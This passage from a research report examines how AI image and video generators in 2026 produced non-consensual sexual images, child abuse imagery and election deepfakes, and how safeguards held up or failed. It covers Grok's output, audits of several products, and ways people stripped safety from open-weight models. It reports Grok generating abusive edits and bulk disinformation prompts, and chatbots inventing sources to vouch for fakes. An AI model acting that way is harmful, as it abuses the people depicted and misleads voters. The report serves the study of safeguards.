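On 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that finds and classifies child sexual abuse material, confirmed that its analysts had found sexualised and topless images of girls aged between 11 and 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of making them with Grok Imagine. The IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) says the images would be criminal under British law and appear to have been created with the tool. The attribution to Grok rests at least partly on the users' claims.

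For days before this, the public had been reporting Grok's pictures of children on X to the IWF, but according to Roch Valley Radio, none had crossed the legal threshold. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the IWF considered the forum images clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from the chatbot on X. CCDH's figure of 23,000 images is therefore not a count of criminal material under British law. The images included a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had altered to show her in a bikini, which is a serious abuse of the girl whether or not it meets the legal threshold.

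Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. That may have been true of the images on X, but the IWF's finding concerned a different product from the same company.

X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online. Some of the images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had deleted the posts containing them.

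The final safeguard, reporting to the authorities, also worked badly. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes figures from a lawsuit by the state of Oregon. Since 2025, xAI had sent more than 135,000 reports to the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation, but fewer than 13,500 were initially usable because the rest lacked information investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The state treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but the companies may also have been looking harder, and the reports are not limited to images made by Grok.

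### What the people in the pictures said

In *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*, Vicens and Satter (2026) describe a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, she found notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. On 5 January, another woman replied to a sexualised image of herself and demanded that it be deleted: "I didn't give you my permission."

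Bouchaud describes several teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as being shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied asking for degrading or sexual versions, and Grok made them.

Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune (2026) that users had turned pictures from her profile into explicit ones, some of which showed her as a minor. She said that X removed her paid, verified status after she complained. She saw the decision to restrict the image editor to paying users as a sign that the company was becoming more committed to its approach.

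Staying off the platform doesn't protect anyone either. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, told PBS that other people can post a picture of you or your child even if you have no account.

### The rest of 2026

In April, X added a new photo editor to the window where users write their own posts, with Grok available for changes. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts this with the earlier setup, in which any user could reply to someone's post and ask for an edit. X later added a setting that lets people stop Grok from editing their pictures. According to AI Productivity, the setting is off by default, users must turn it on for each picture, and it came first to the iPhone app. Few people think about image abuse when they upload a photo, so the setting will mostly protect those who already know about the danger.

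The problem persisted in June. WIRED reporters checked hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, according to Social Media Today. Some showed real women without their consent, including congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* adds that the material soon disappeared. Two months earlier, X had said that it prohibited users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent or using its tools to undress real people.

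WIRED's finding can't be turned into a failure rate because the reporters saw only creations that users had shared through public links, and some were stylised or showed invented people. A link that still works in June doesn't prove that someone made the image after January. But the finding does show that xAI was hosting such material on its own website months after promising to stop it, and removed it only after a reporter asked about it. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view in June that xAI had not built in proper safeguards from the start, and that the commissioner had yet to see evidence that the new ones worked.

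The company kept blaming users, and in July it sued one of them (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). It gave its fullest defence in November, in response to lawsuits from Oregon and Virginia. It said that the people who made this material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that classifiers now screen every prompt and finished image. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, adequate filters on prompts and outputs, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how users got round its rules.

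In January, people got what they wanted by asking for it in plain words under a stranger's photograph, so attempts to defeat the filters can't explain most of what happened that month. They don't explain the Taylor Swift video either. Some abusers surely did work hard to get past the filters, and the forum users the IWF found may have been among them. In its November statement, the company doesn't say when it introduced the classifiers. If they were already checking every image in December, the company had set them to allow most of these pictures.

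### The model or the social network?

Thin safeguards were the underlying cause of the harm, and publication on X made it far larger. If Grok had blocked edits that undressed real people, X would have had very little to publish. A company can run a social feed without allowing such edits. OpenAI had launched Sora 2 with its own feed three months earlier and required real people's consent.

Thin safeguards also did damage where X played little part. Grok Imagine produced the Taylor Swift video and, it appears, the criminal images on the dark web forum. Keeping Grok's edits private would have spared many women public humiliation, but it would not have prevented the video or the forum images.

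Grok's connection to X increased the number of images. The editing button had already been announced when Musk posted his bikini picture, but the 14-fold jump came only afterwards, as users saw the results in their feeds and copied them. Volume then fell when X began to charge, although Grok would still make the same pictures. Public posting also made each image worse for its subject, because it appeared under her own post, where her followers could see it, on a service that together with Grok had about 550 million monthly users.

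These numbers probably overstate X's share of the harm, because both counts include only what Grok posted publicly there. Nobody outside the company knows how many sexual images of real people users made in the app or on the website, where the limits came later and the IWF's evidence suggests the material was worse.

X had a problem with sexual abuse before Grok could edit pictures. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes years of it, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post inviting users to see their neighbours without clothes. If Grok had refused to make sexualised images, some of its users would have gone to one of the many specialised "nudifying" tools.

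Most of the people who flooded X with requests in January probably would not have bothered with a specialised tool instead. While Grok was making 6,700 sexualised images an hour, Oh found that the five other leading sites for such material averaged 79. Even if each of the five made that many, Grok was making about 17 times as many as all of them together. The specialised tools were already available, and the people making requests on X had mostly not been using them at anything like Grok's rate.

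## How readily do the major products fake politicians, celebrities and films?

Most major image generators will make convincing false evidence about an election on request. All six that the Brennan Center tested in spring 2026 did so, and by October only OpenAI had clearly improved its safeguards. Over a longer period, OpenAI and Google have both relaxed their rules on pictures of public figures. Disputes over video generators have mainly involved actors and film characters, and companies added limits only after releasing their products.

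### The same prompts, six months apart

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, based its prompts on conspiracy theories that recur at every American election, such as mail ballot fraud or fake ballots appearing after the polls close. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the method to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers wanted 100 prompts to show that someone could make such material in bulk. Most chatbots refused to write them, but Grok wrote all 100, though it noted that some could lead to civil unrest.

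*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes one of Grok's replies: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden suspects this came from Grok's published instructions, which ruled out things like help with nuclear bombs but did not mention elections. In a later run, Grok left out the remark but still wrote the prompts.

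Every tool the researchers tried then produced deceptive material. The results included pictures of someone cramming mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on people registering voters, and a federal memo claiming there were millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that nobody had asked for. Chomnalez and Rubinson had seen the same in their 2025 test of Google's Nano Banana Pro. When they asked for an MSNBC broadcast of a false story, the picture included one of the network's real anchors.

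All six chatbots that the Brennan Center questioned disputed every one of the same conspiracy theories in writing, even under repeated pressure. One company can therefore give a user both a correct explanation of why a fraud claim is false and a picture that seems to prove the claim. The companies' models can evidently recognise these claims, so the weakness is in how the companies apply that ability to pictures.

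In October, the researchers reran their image prompts. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. The table combines Ahmed's account with details from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Drew cartoons instead |
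| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates these results. Gemini made fakes in both rounds, and only their realism and the clarity of their labels changed. Meta AI did become more permissive, but the example is a single prompt. Filters can be erratic enough to let one prompt through by chance, as OpenAI's were in 2024. The evidence for OpenAI's improvement is better, because ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons and the company had announced the change.

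OpenAI also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled fictional, while the faster version removed the label on request. In October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused.

### A cartoon instead of a refusal

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October), ChatGPT now draws a stylised illustration when a user asks for a picture that shows election interference or might discourage people from voting. The company wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

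This is a sensible compromise, since a cartoon of a stuffed ballot box can still make a political point but is useless as fake evidence. However, people with legitimate reasons for wanting realistic images also get cartoons, such as a film-maker storyboarding a thriller about a stolen election or a county office preparing photographs to train its poll workers.

Runway's partial refusal worked less well. When the researchers asked for someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead, and Gemini then put the ballots back. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. It would have left the user without a nearly finished picture to edit, but Gemini could also make fakes from scratch, so stricter rules at Runway alone would not have prevented this fake.

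### False pictures of candidates

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a much worse result for OpenAI on 28 October, six days before the midterm elections. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about candidates in 80% of cases.

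The two findings are compatible because they concern different subjects. The Brennan Center's prompts were mostly about voting itself, which OpenAI's cartoon rule covers. A false picture can embarrass a candidate without showing any interference with an election, so the rule may not apply. OpenAI's 2025 policy also allows pictures of adult public figures who have not opted out. But its system card for Images 2.5 lists fabricated and compromising pictures of real people among the content OpenAI guards against. A realistic picture of a candidate doing something disgraceful that never happened would seem to fail OpenAI's own standard.

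The 80% is a rough estimate, because audits of this kind tend to be small. Chomnalez and Rubinson used 30 false claims in their test of Nano Banana Pro, also for NewsGuard. In a test of that size, 80% would be 24 pictures, which is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%.

ChatGPT used to be much stricter about candidates. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about that year's presidential election on each of four image generators. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about the candidates, according to Verdict. Across all 160 attempts, 41% produced election disinformation. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%.

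CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all 15, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. By October 2025, ChatGPT was in the middle of the range, allowing about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Gemini had been one of the most restrictive models in the centre's tests until that month, when Google released a new image generator that made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift, among others.

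Two months later, Nano Banana Pro complied with all nine of Chomnalez and Rubinson's prompts that involved public figures. One picture showed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at a government podium, announcing a medical finding that does not exist. Google asked to see the pictures but did not comment on them.

Grok has had fewer limits than its rivals since it gained its first image generator in August 2024, long before it produced the sexualised images of early 2026. Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, found Grok at least 35% more likely than DALL·E and Midjourney to produce false or misleading images about major news topics.

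The Tow Center's test measures which people a product will depict, not whether the pictures are deceptive, since a politician shown at a protest may really have attended one. NewsGuard's tests come closer to measuring harm because every prompt was based on a claim known to be false.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

These audits measure how willing a product is to make a fake. The number of people misled depends on more than that, roughly as follows:

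$$\text{people misled}\approx N\cdot c\cdot v\cdot b.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts to make a fake, $c$ is the share that succeed, $v$ is the average number of people who see each fake, and $b$ is the share of those people who believe it. An audit estimates only $c$, and only for the prompts the testers chose. The other numbers can vary far more, since one fake may reach ten people and another ten million.

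A low compliance rate does not stop someone who keeps trying. Suppose a generator refuses 80% of requests for a certain fake, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. Refusals therefore do more to discourage casual users than to stop an organised campaign. Discouraging casual users still matters, since they probably made most of the images that flooded X in January.

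EconoTimes reports that by 26 October NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterms, which appeared 432 times across 12 platforms. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud. The count includes claims that people spread without AI, and it doesn't show how many voters saw the claims or changed their minds because of them.

Political fakes have appeared in real campaigns. According to the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, used deepfake videos that misrepresented opposing candidates. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as probably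 AI-generated and linked to Russia, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. A party committee or a foreign operation has the money and patience to find a tool that works, so these cases are poor evidence that stricter consumer products would have prevented the fakes.

Tuquero (2024) concluded in *'Not the AI election'* that AI did not define the 2024 presidential campaign, although many people had expected a flood of deepfakes and the generators of the time did produce false pictures in tests. This is a reason for caution about larger claims about deepfakes. But some generators were stricter then, which may have helped, and today's pictures are more realistic, so later elections may not go the same way.

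### Can viewers rely on labels?

Labelling, which could warn people that what they are seeing is fake, currently works badly. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots whether its fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even with pictures they had made themselves, and some made up an event or a photographer to explain the image. In a similar NewsGuard test using videos from OpenAI's Sora, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to recognise videos without watermarks as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026).

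A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free tools for detecting those images. When the Brennan Center repeated its detection test afterwards, the chatbots still failed. Norden points out that the law doesn't require one company's tool to detect another's marks. Someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several tools, and a negative result from OpenAI's checker doesn't rule out that another company's generator made the picture.

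Gemini's visible watermark warned people who had no reason to check a picture, which the invisible one can't do. Chomnalez and Rubinson found the visible mark easy to remove, but it would have stayed on pictures that people shared without meaning to deceive.

### Sora 2: strict on faces, looser on characters

OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with stricter rules on real people than ChatGPT had. In the Tow Center's test, the Sora app showed a person only if that person had opted in through the cameo feature, while ChatGPT showed about half of the same figures without any opt-in. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, still made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

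The consent rule applied only to living people, and users soon made videos of dead ones. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate, which objected to disrespectful clips. The pause covered only King, whose estate was able to negotiate for him. The relatives of most dead people lack that influence and may not know that a video exists.

OpenAI was also lax about film and cartoon characters at first. Within days of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for faces. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and xAI also allowed copyrighted characters when they first released their generators, and suggests that companies may do this to attract attention at launch. That would explain why companies with capable lawyers keep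 repeating the lapse, but it is a guess about their motives.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the Sora app and API. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites reports that OpenAI had moved computing power to coding and business products. Daily users had reportedly fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 for each remaining daily user.

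The reported reasons are about money and computing, and a more permissive Sora would have had the same high cost per video. Critics of safeguards could argue that the limits drove users away, since many had come to make videos of famous characters. That may be partly true, but users may also have lost interest as the novelty wore off.

### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. A clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt soon drew protests from Hollywood. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called the model "blatant infringement", and Disney sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop letting users generate Disney's characters. ByteDance replied that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses.

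Six major studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. Blocking requests does not change what the model has learned, so the filter has to catch each new way of describing a character. Removing the films from the training data would change what the model learns, but ByteDance would have to train a new model, which might be worse. ByteDance has not disclosed what it trained Seedance on.

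When ByteDance added Seedance to CapCut, its video-editing app, it began blocking uploaded pictures that contain real faces or copyrighted characters and putting an invisible watermark on finished videos. The block on faces also stops people from animating pictures of themselves. OpenAI's cameo feature was better in this respect because it let consenting people appear.

The block also has gaps. A check on uploaded pictures can't catch a character that the model learned in training and the user describes in words. ByteDance also offers Seedance through APIs, including those of other companies, and according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* it was unclear whether the new safeguards applied there. The dispute with the studios was unresolved when the article appeared.

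The new limits had no obvious ill effect on Seedance. It ranked in the top two on both main video leaderboards when it reached CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users. But those rankings may not reflect restrictions that exist only in CapCut, so they don't rule out an ill effect.

### Do safeguards tighten or loosen over time?

The before-and-after comparisons point in both directions.

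| Product and subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, candidates | March 2024: produced disinformation in 65% of election tests | August 2024: blocked all requests for Biden and Trump | tighter |
| ChatGPT, candidates | March 2024: blocked every prompt | October 2026: made false pictures in 80% of cases | looser |
| ChatGPT, election fraud | Spring 2026: some realistic fakes | October 2026: cartoons | tighter |
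| Gemini, public figures | Before October 2025: among the strictest | December 2025: all nine prompts worked | looser |
| Gemini, labels | Spring 2026: visible watermark | October 2026: invisible only | looser |
| Sora 2, film characters | September 2025: widely allowed | October 2025: OpenAI promised more control for rights holders | tighter |
| Seedance 2.0, faces and characters | February 2026: Cruise and Pitt clip | On CapCut: uploads blocked | tighter |

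Only the Brennan Center's retest used the same prompts twice. The 2024 and 2026 figures for ChatGPT come from separate tests with differently worded prompts, but the change from blocking everything to allowing most things is too large for wording alone to explain.

Between spring and October 2026, a period of frequent releases, only two of the six products became looser. Three barely changed, and OpenAI, which competes with all the others, became stricter on election fraud. Competition therefore doesn't seem to steadily weaken safeguards overall, though it may weaken particular rules. OpenAI and Google both relaxed their limits on public figures when they launched new image models, which is when companies most want people to talk about their products.

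OpenAI's wish to allow satire may also explain that loosening. Politicians have also made synthetic videos seem normal. Andrew Cuomo used AI in a campaign advertisement to show himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows, and CJR argues that such videos make it easier for companies to justify weaker protections.

Companies have mostly tightened their limits after pressure from someone influential or as an election approached. Studios and a famous estate got new limits within weeks or months. Ordinary people whose faces appear in fakes rarely have such influence. Candidates have some, but got less protection from ChatGPT in 2026 than in 2024. Limits introduced for an election may also be temporary. Stability AI lifted its blocks on political pictures two weeks after the 2024 vote, and OpenAI introduced its cartoon rule only two weeks before the midterms.

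Protection against being faked can also weaken without any company changing its rules. OpenAI decided to withdraw Sora, which required consent for real faces, just as ByteDance was bringing Seedance to hundreds of millions of CapCut users. Anyone who moved from Sora to a third-party service running Seedance may have found fewer limits.

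## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce most of its safeguards. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can check every request and tighten its rules quickly, but the developer of an open-weight model controls only how the model behaves when people first download it. That default behavior appears to matter a good deal for casual users but very little for someone determined to make abusive pictures.

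### Which safeguards survive

Request filters, steering and output checks run alongside the model, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out in August 2022 with a classifier to block sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who downloaded the model could trivially switch the classifier off.

Safety tuning lasts longer because it changes the model's weights, so every copy includes it. But further training can reverse it, and Kamachee and colleagues describe most current methods as brittle. Some newer methods are harder to reverse. One of them, GIFT, resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. That makes tampering harder, but someone with more time and computing power may still succeed.

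Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard. If a model never learned to draw something, it has no suppressed ability to restore, so a user has to find suitable pictures and train the model on them. This always works with enough training, but it takes more effort than switching off a safety filter. Filtering the data also leaves gaps, because a model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture.

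These barriers are lower than they seem because only one person has to overcome them. Someone who has retrained a model can share the result, and everyone else just downloads it. If retraining takes $E$ hours, $n$ people use the result, and each needs $d$ hours to find and install it, the average effort is

$$\frac{E}{n}+d.$$

Suppose retraining a model to remove its safety tuning takes 200 hours, and 10,000 people use the result after each spending ten minutes finding it. That averages just over 11 minutes per person. Doubling the retraining time would add only 72 seconds to the average, while doubling the search time would add ten minutes. Stronger tuning therefore helps mainly if it stops anyone from retraining the model at all. Otherwise, the sites that host the altered models have more influence than the original developer.

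### How safe are the models people share?

Most safety studies test a few well-known models, but many people use versions that others have adapted, for example to imitate a drawing style. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of attack to test more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing AI models.

Researchers often count an attack as successful if a detector flags the picture. Han and colleagues found that this method substantially overestimated the danger, because some flagged pictures no longer showed what the attacker had asked for and others were badly distorted. They instead counted only pictures that matched the harmful request and looked plausible.

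Many adapted models remained fairly safe even without added filters. Adapting a model for another purpose doesn't necessarily destroy its safety, though how much it weakens it varies widely. This is good evidence that a developer's safety defaults can persist in versions that other people make.

Two kinds of model stood out as high-risk. Some openly advertised sexual content, while others looked harmless and were found to be unsafe only through systematic tests. Someone who wants a watercolour model for a school project, for example, would have no warning that a model was of the second kind. A model can become less safe by accident, since even fine-tuning on safe pictures had this effect on Friedrich and colleagues' clean model.

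The original models may also be getting riskier. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that, among eight open models, the risks grew as the models got better at making images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that, with external safeguards switched off, generators built on multimodal language models tended to make more unsafe images than diffusion models. This could happen without developers becoming careless, because a model that follows requests more accurately will also follow harmful ones more accurately, unless its developer trains it not to.

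### How a few video models came to dominate

In autumn 2025, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video generators in three ordinary Reddit communities and three sexual ones. They did the same for adapted models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The table shows each family's share of the results.

| Model family | Ordinary Reddit communities (%) | Sexual Reddit communities (%) | Ordinary adapted models (%) | Sexual adapted models (%) |
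|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 62.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 | 6.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| The other six | 40.7 | 7.9 | 23.8 | 8.5 |

Two model families accounted for more than 85% of the results in the sexual communities. The researchers say all four named families are used disproportionately for sexual content, but only Wan 2.x had a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content on every measure. Wan 2.x leads partly because it is popular overall. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones.

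Search results measure use only indirectly, and most sexual videos need not involve a real person. The researchers assume that people make non-consensual sexual videos with the same models they prefer for sexual videos in general. That is plausible because both uses need realistic bodies and movement.

A model like Wan 2.x becomes a tool for abuse in several steps. The developer publishes the weights, and other people train specialised versions or small add-ons and upload them to sharing sites. Others modify those versions and upload them again. Finally, someone builds a simple app that runs one of them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills make fake nudes of adults within minutes.

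There are few developers and sharing sites but many modifiers, apps and users, so Kamachee and colleagues think developers and sites are the best places to intervene. They want developers to:

- filter sexual material out of the training data;
- tune models in ways that resist retraining;
- test whether the safeguards survive an attempt to retrain the model;
- release models in stages, so that problems appear while the developer can still fix them.

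In their own documents, none of the ten developers reported safety tuning, a staged release or a test of whether safeguards survived retraining. Five had licences that banned non-consensual intimate imagery, but a developer can't enforce a licence on somebody's home computer. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering sexual content from Wan's training data, and didn't answer the researchers' questions about it. Some developers may have done more than they published. CogVideoX's developers, the only ones to reply, said they had filtered data and run tests that their report didn't mention.

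### What hosting sites can stop

Sharing sites can make altered models harder to find, but they also have to deal with copies. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, and the most popular had more than 19 million downloads. About 76% were for sexual or nude images and 38% for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with some in both groups. They put 1,105 in a category for minors in sexual contexts.

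The study's definition is broad and includes pornography of invented adults, which is legal in many countries. But copying makes the models hard to remove. About 41% had copies on another site, and 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. When Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models appeared the next day on an archive site with no published content policy.

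The following month, Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people, under pressure from payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had just counted almost 35,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the models, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the policy meant Civitai would remove all the models in the study.

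Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Even so, the ban probably did some good. If Hugging Face received about 5,000 of some 35,000 models, most did not reappear there, although other sites may have kept them. In their 2026 keyword search, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models for making likenesses of real people across all eight sites. Keyword searches miss models with disguised names, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

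### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone use a model in a browser without downloading it, often for free. Request filters and output checks can work there because the user doesn't control the computer running the model.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) took the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

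The investigators also tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to a plain six-word request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so few involved celebrities.

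The investigators call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could be too high for editing tools in general. People whom ChatGPT has refused have more reason to try an unknown Space than people who want to remove a background, which ChatGPT can do. Some users probably also rephrased a request after getting an error, which would count as a new request. An AI model classified the requests, and the investigators checked only some of its answers. Even with these uncertainties, 50 requests for sexual images of children in a single week is alarming.

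In a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on it. The company also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

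A single filter may be impractical for Hugging Face's 1.5 million Spaces, which all run different code. But a week after publishing *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make non-consensual intimate images. The prototype doesn't filter requests, but Hugging Face could use it to identify which Spaces need a filter or should be removed. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the report's findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

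### The case for open models

Open weights make much of the research on safeguards possible. Yousaf and colleagues, for example, needed the same model before and after safety tuning. Bouchaud and Semenzin could read public code to see which Spaces had filters, but nobody outside xAI could inspect Grok's filters this way. The pair also used an open-weight model to sort the requests, which spared their staff from reading many of them.

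Open models also give users privacy and independence. Someone who edits family photographs on their own computer doesn't have to send them to a company. An illustrator of crime fiction can work without a filter that refuses violent scenes, and no company can change the rules without notice.

Kamachee and colleagues don't want to ban open models, which they say help keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They also recognise that adults may want to make sexual images with everyone's consent. A model needs nearly the same abilities to make those images as to make abusive ones, and its weights contain no information about whether the person in a picture agreed. A hosted service can at least ask for consent, as Sora 2 did. The developer of a downloadable model has to choose between allowing both uses and making both harder.

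### How much does the default matter?

Three generations of Stable Diffusion give the most direct evidence. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but not for version 1. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual pictures and adapted models listed on Civitai for each generation. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

| Generation | Search results for sexual pictures | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual share of adapted models (%) | Other adapted models |
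|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | more than 179,000 | 37,075 | 33 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | 17 | about 900 |
| SDXL | more than 300,000 | 19,015 | 41 | about 28,000 |

People built about 200 times fewer sexual models on version 2 than on version 1, but they also built about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. Most of the drop in sexual models therefore happened because few people built anything on version 2. The sexual share of all models is a better guide to the filter's own effect, and it was about half as large for version 2 as for version 1.

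The filter may also have contributed to version 2.0's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content, though others disliked its handling of celebrities and artists' styles. A developer that filters strictly may therefore lose users to a rival, or to its own older model. Version 1 was still available, so the total number of sexual images may have barely fallen.

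It is less clear whether Stability AI also filtered sexual material out of SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how heavily people used the model for sexual content that the company had gone back to training on such material, but the company didn't say in its report on the model. Civitai's Justin Maier believed the data had been filtered. If Maier was right, users overcame that filter on a large scale.

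Closed products give stronger evidence that convenience matters. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 with several layers of safeguards four months before Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out. Researchers got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make fake nudes of particular people at scale. By contrast, Grok's one-click editing far outpaced the existing specialised undressing tools in January 2026.

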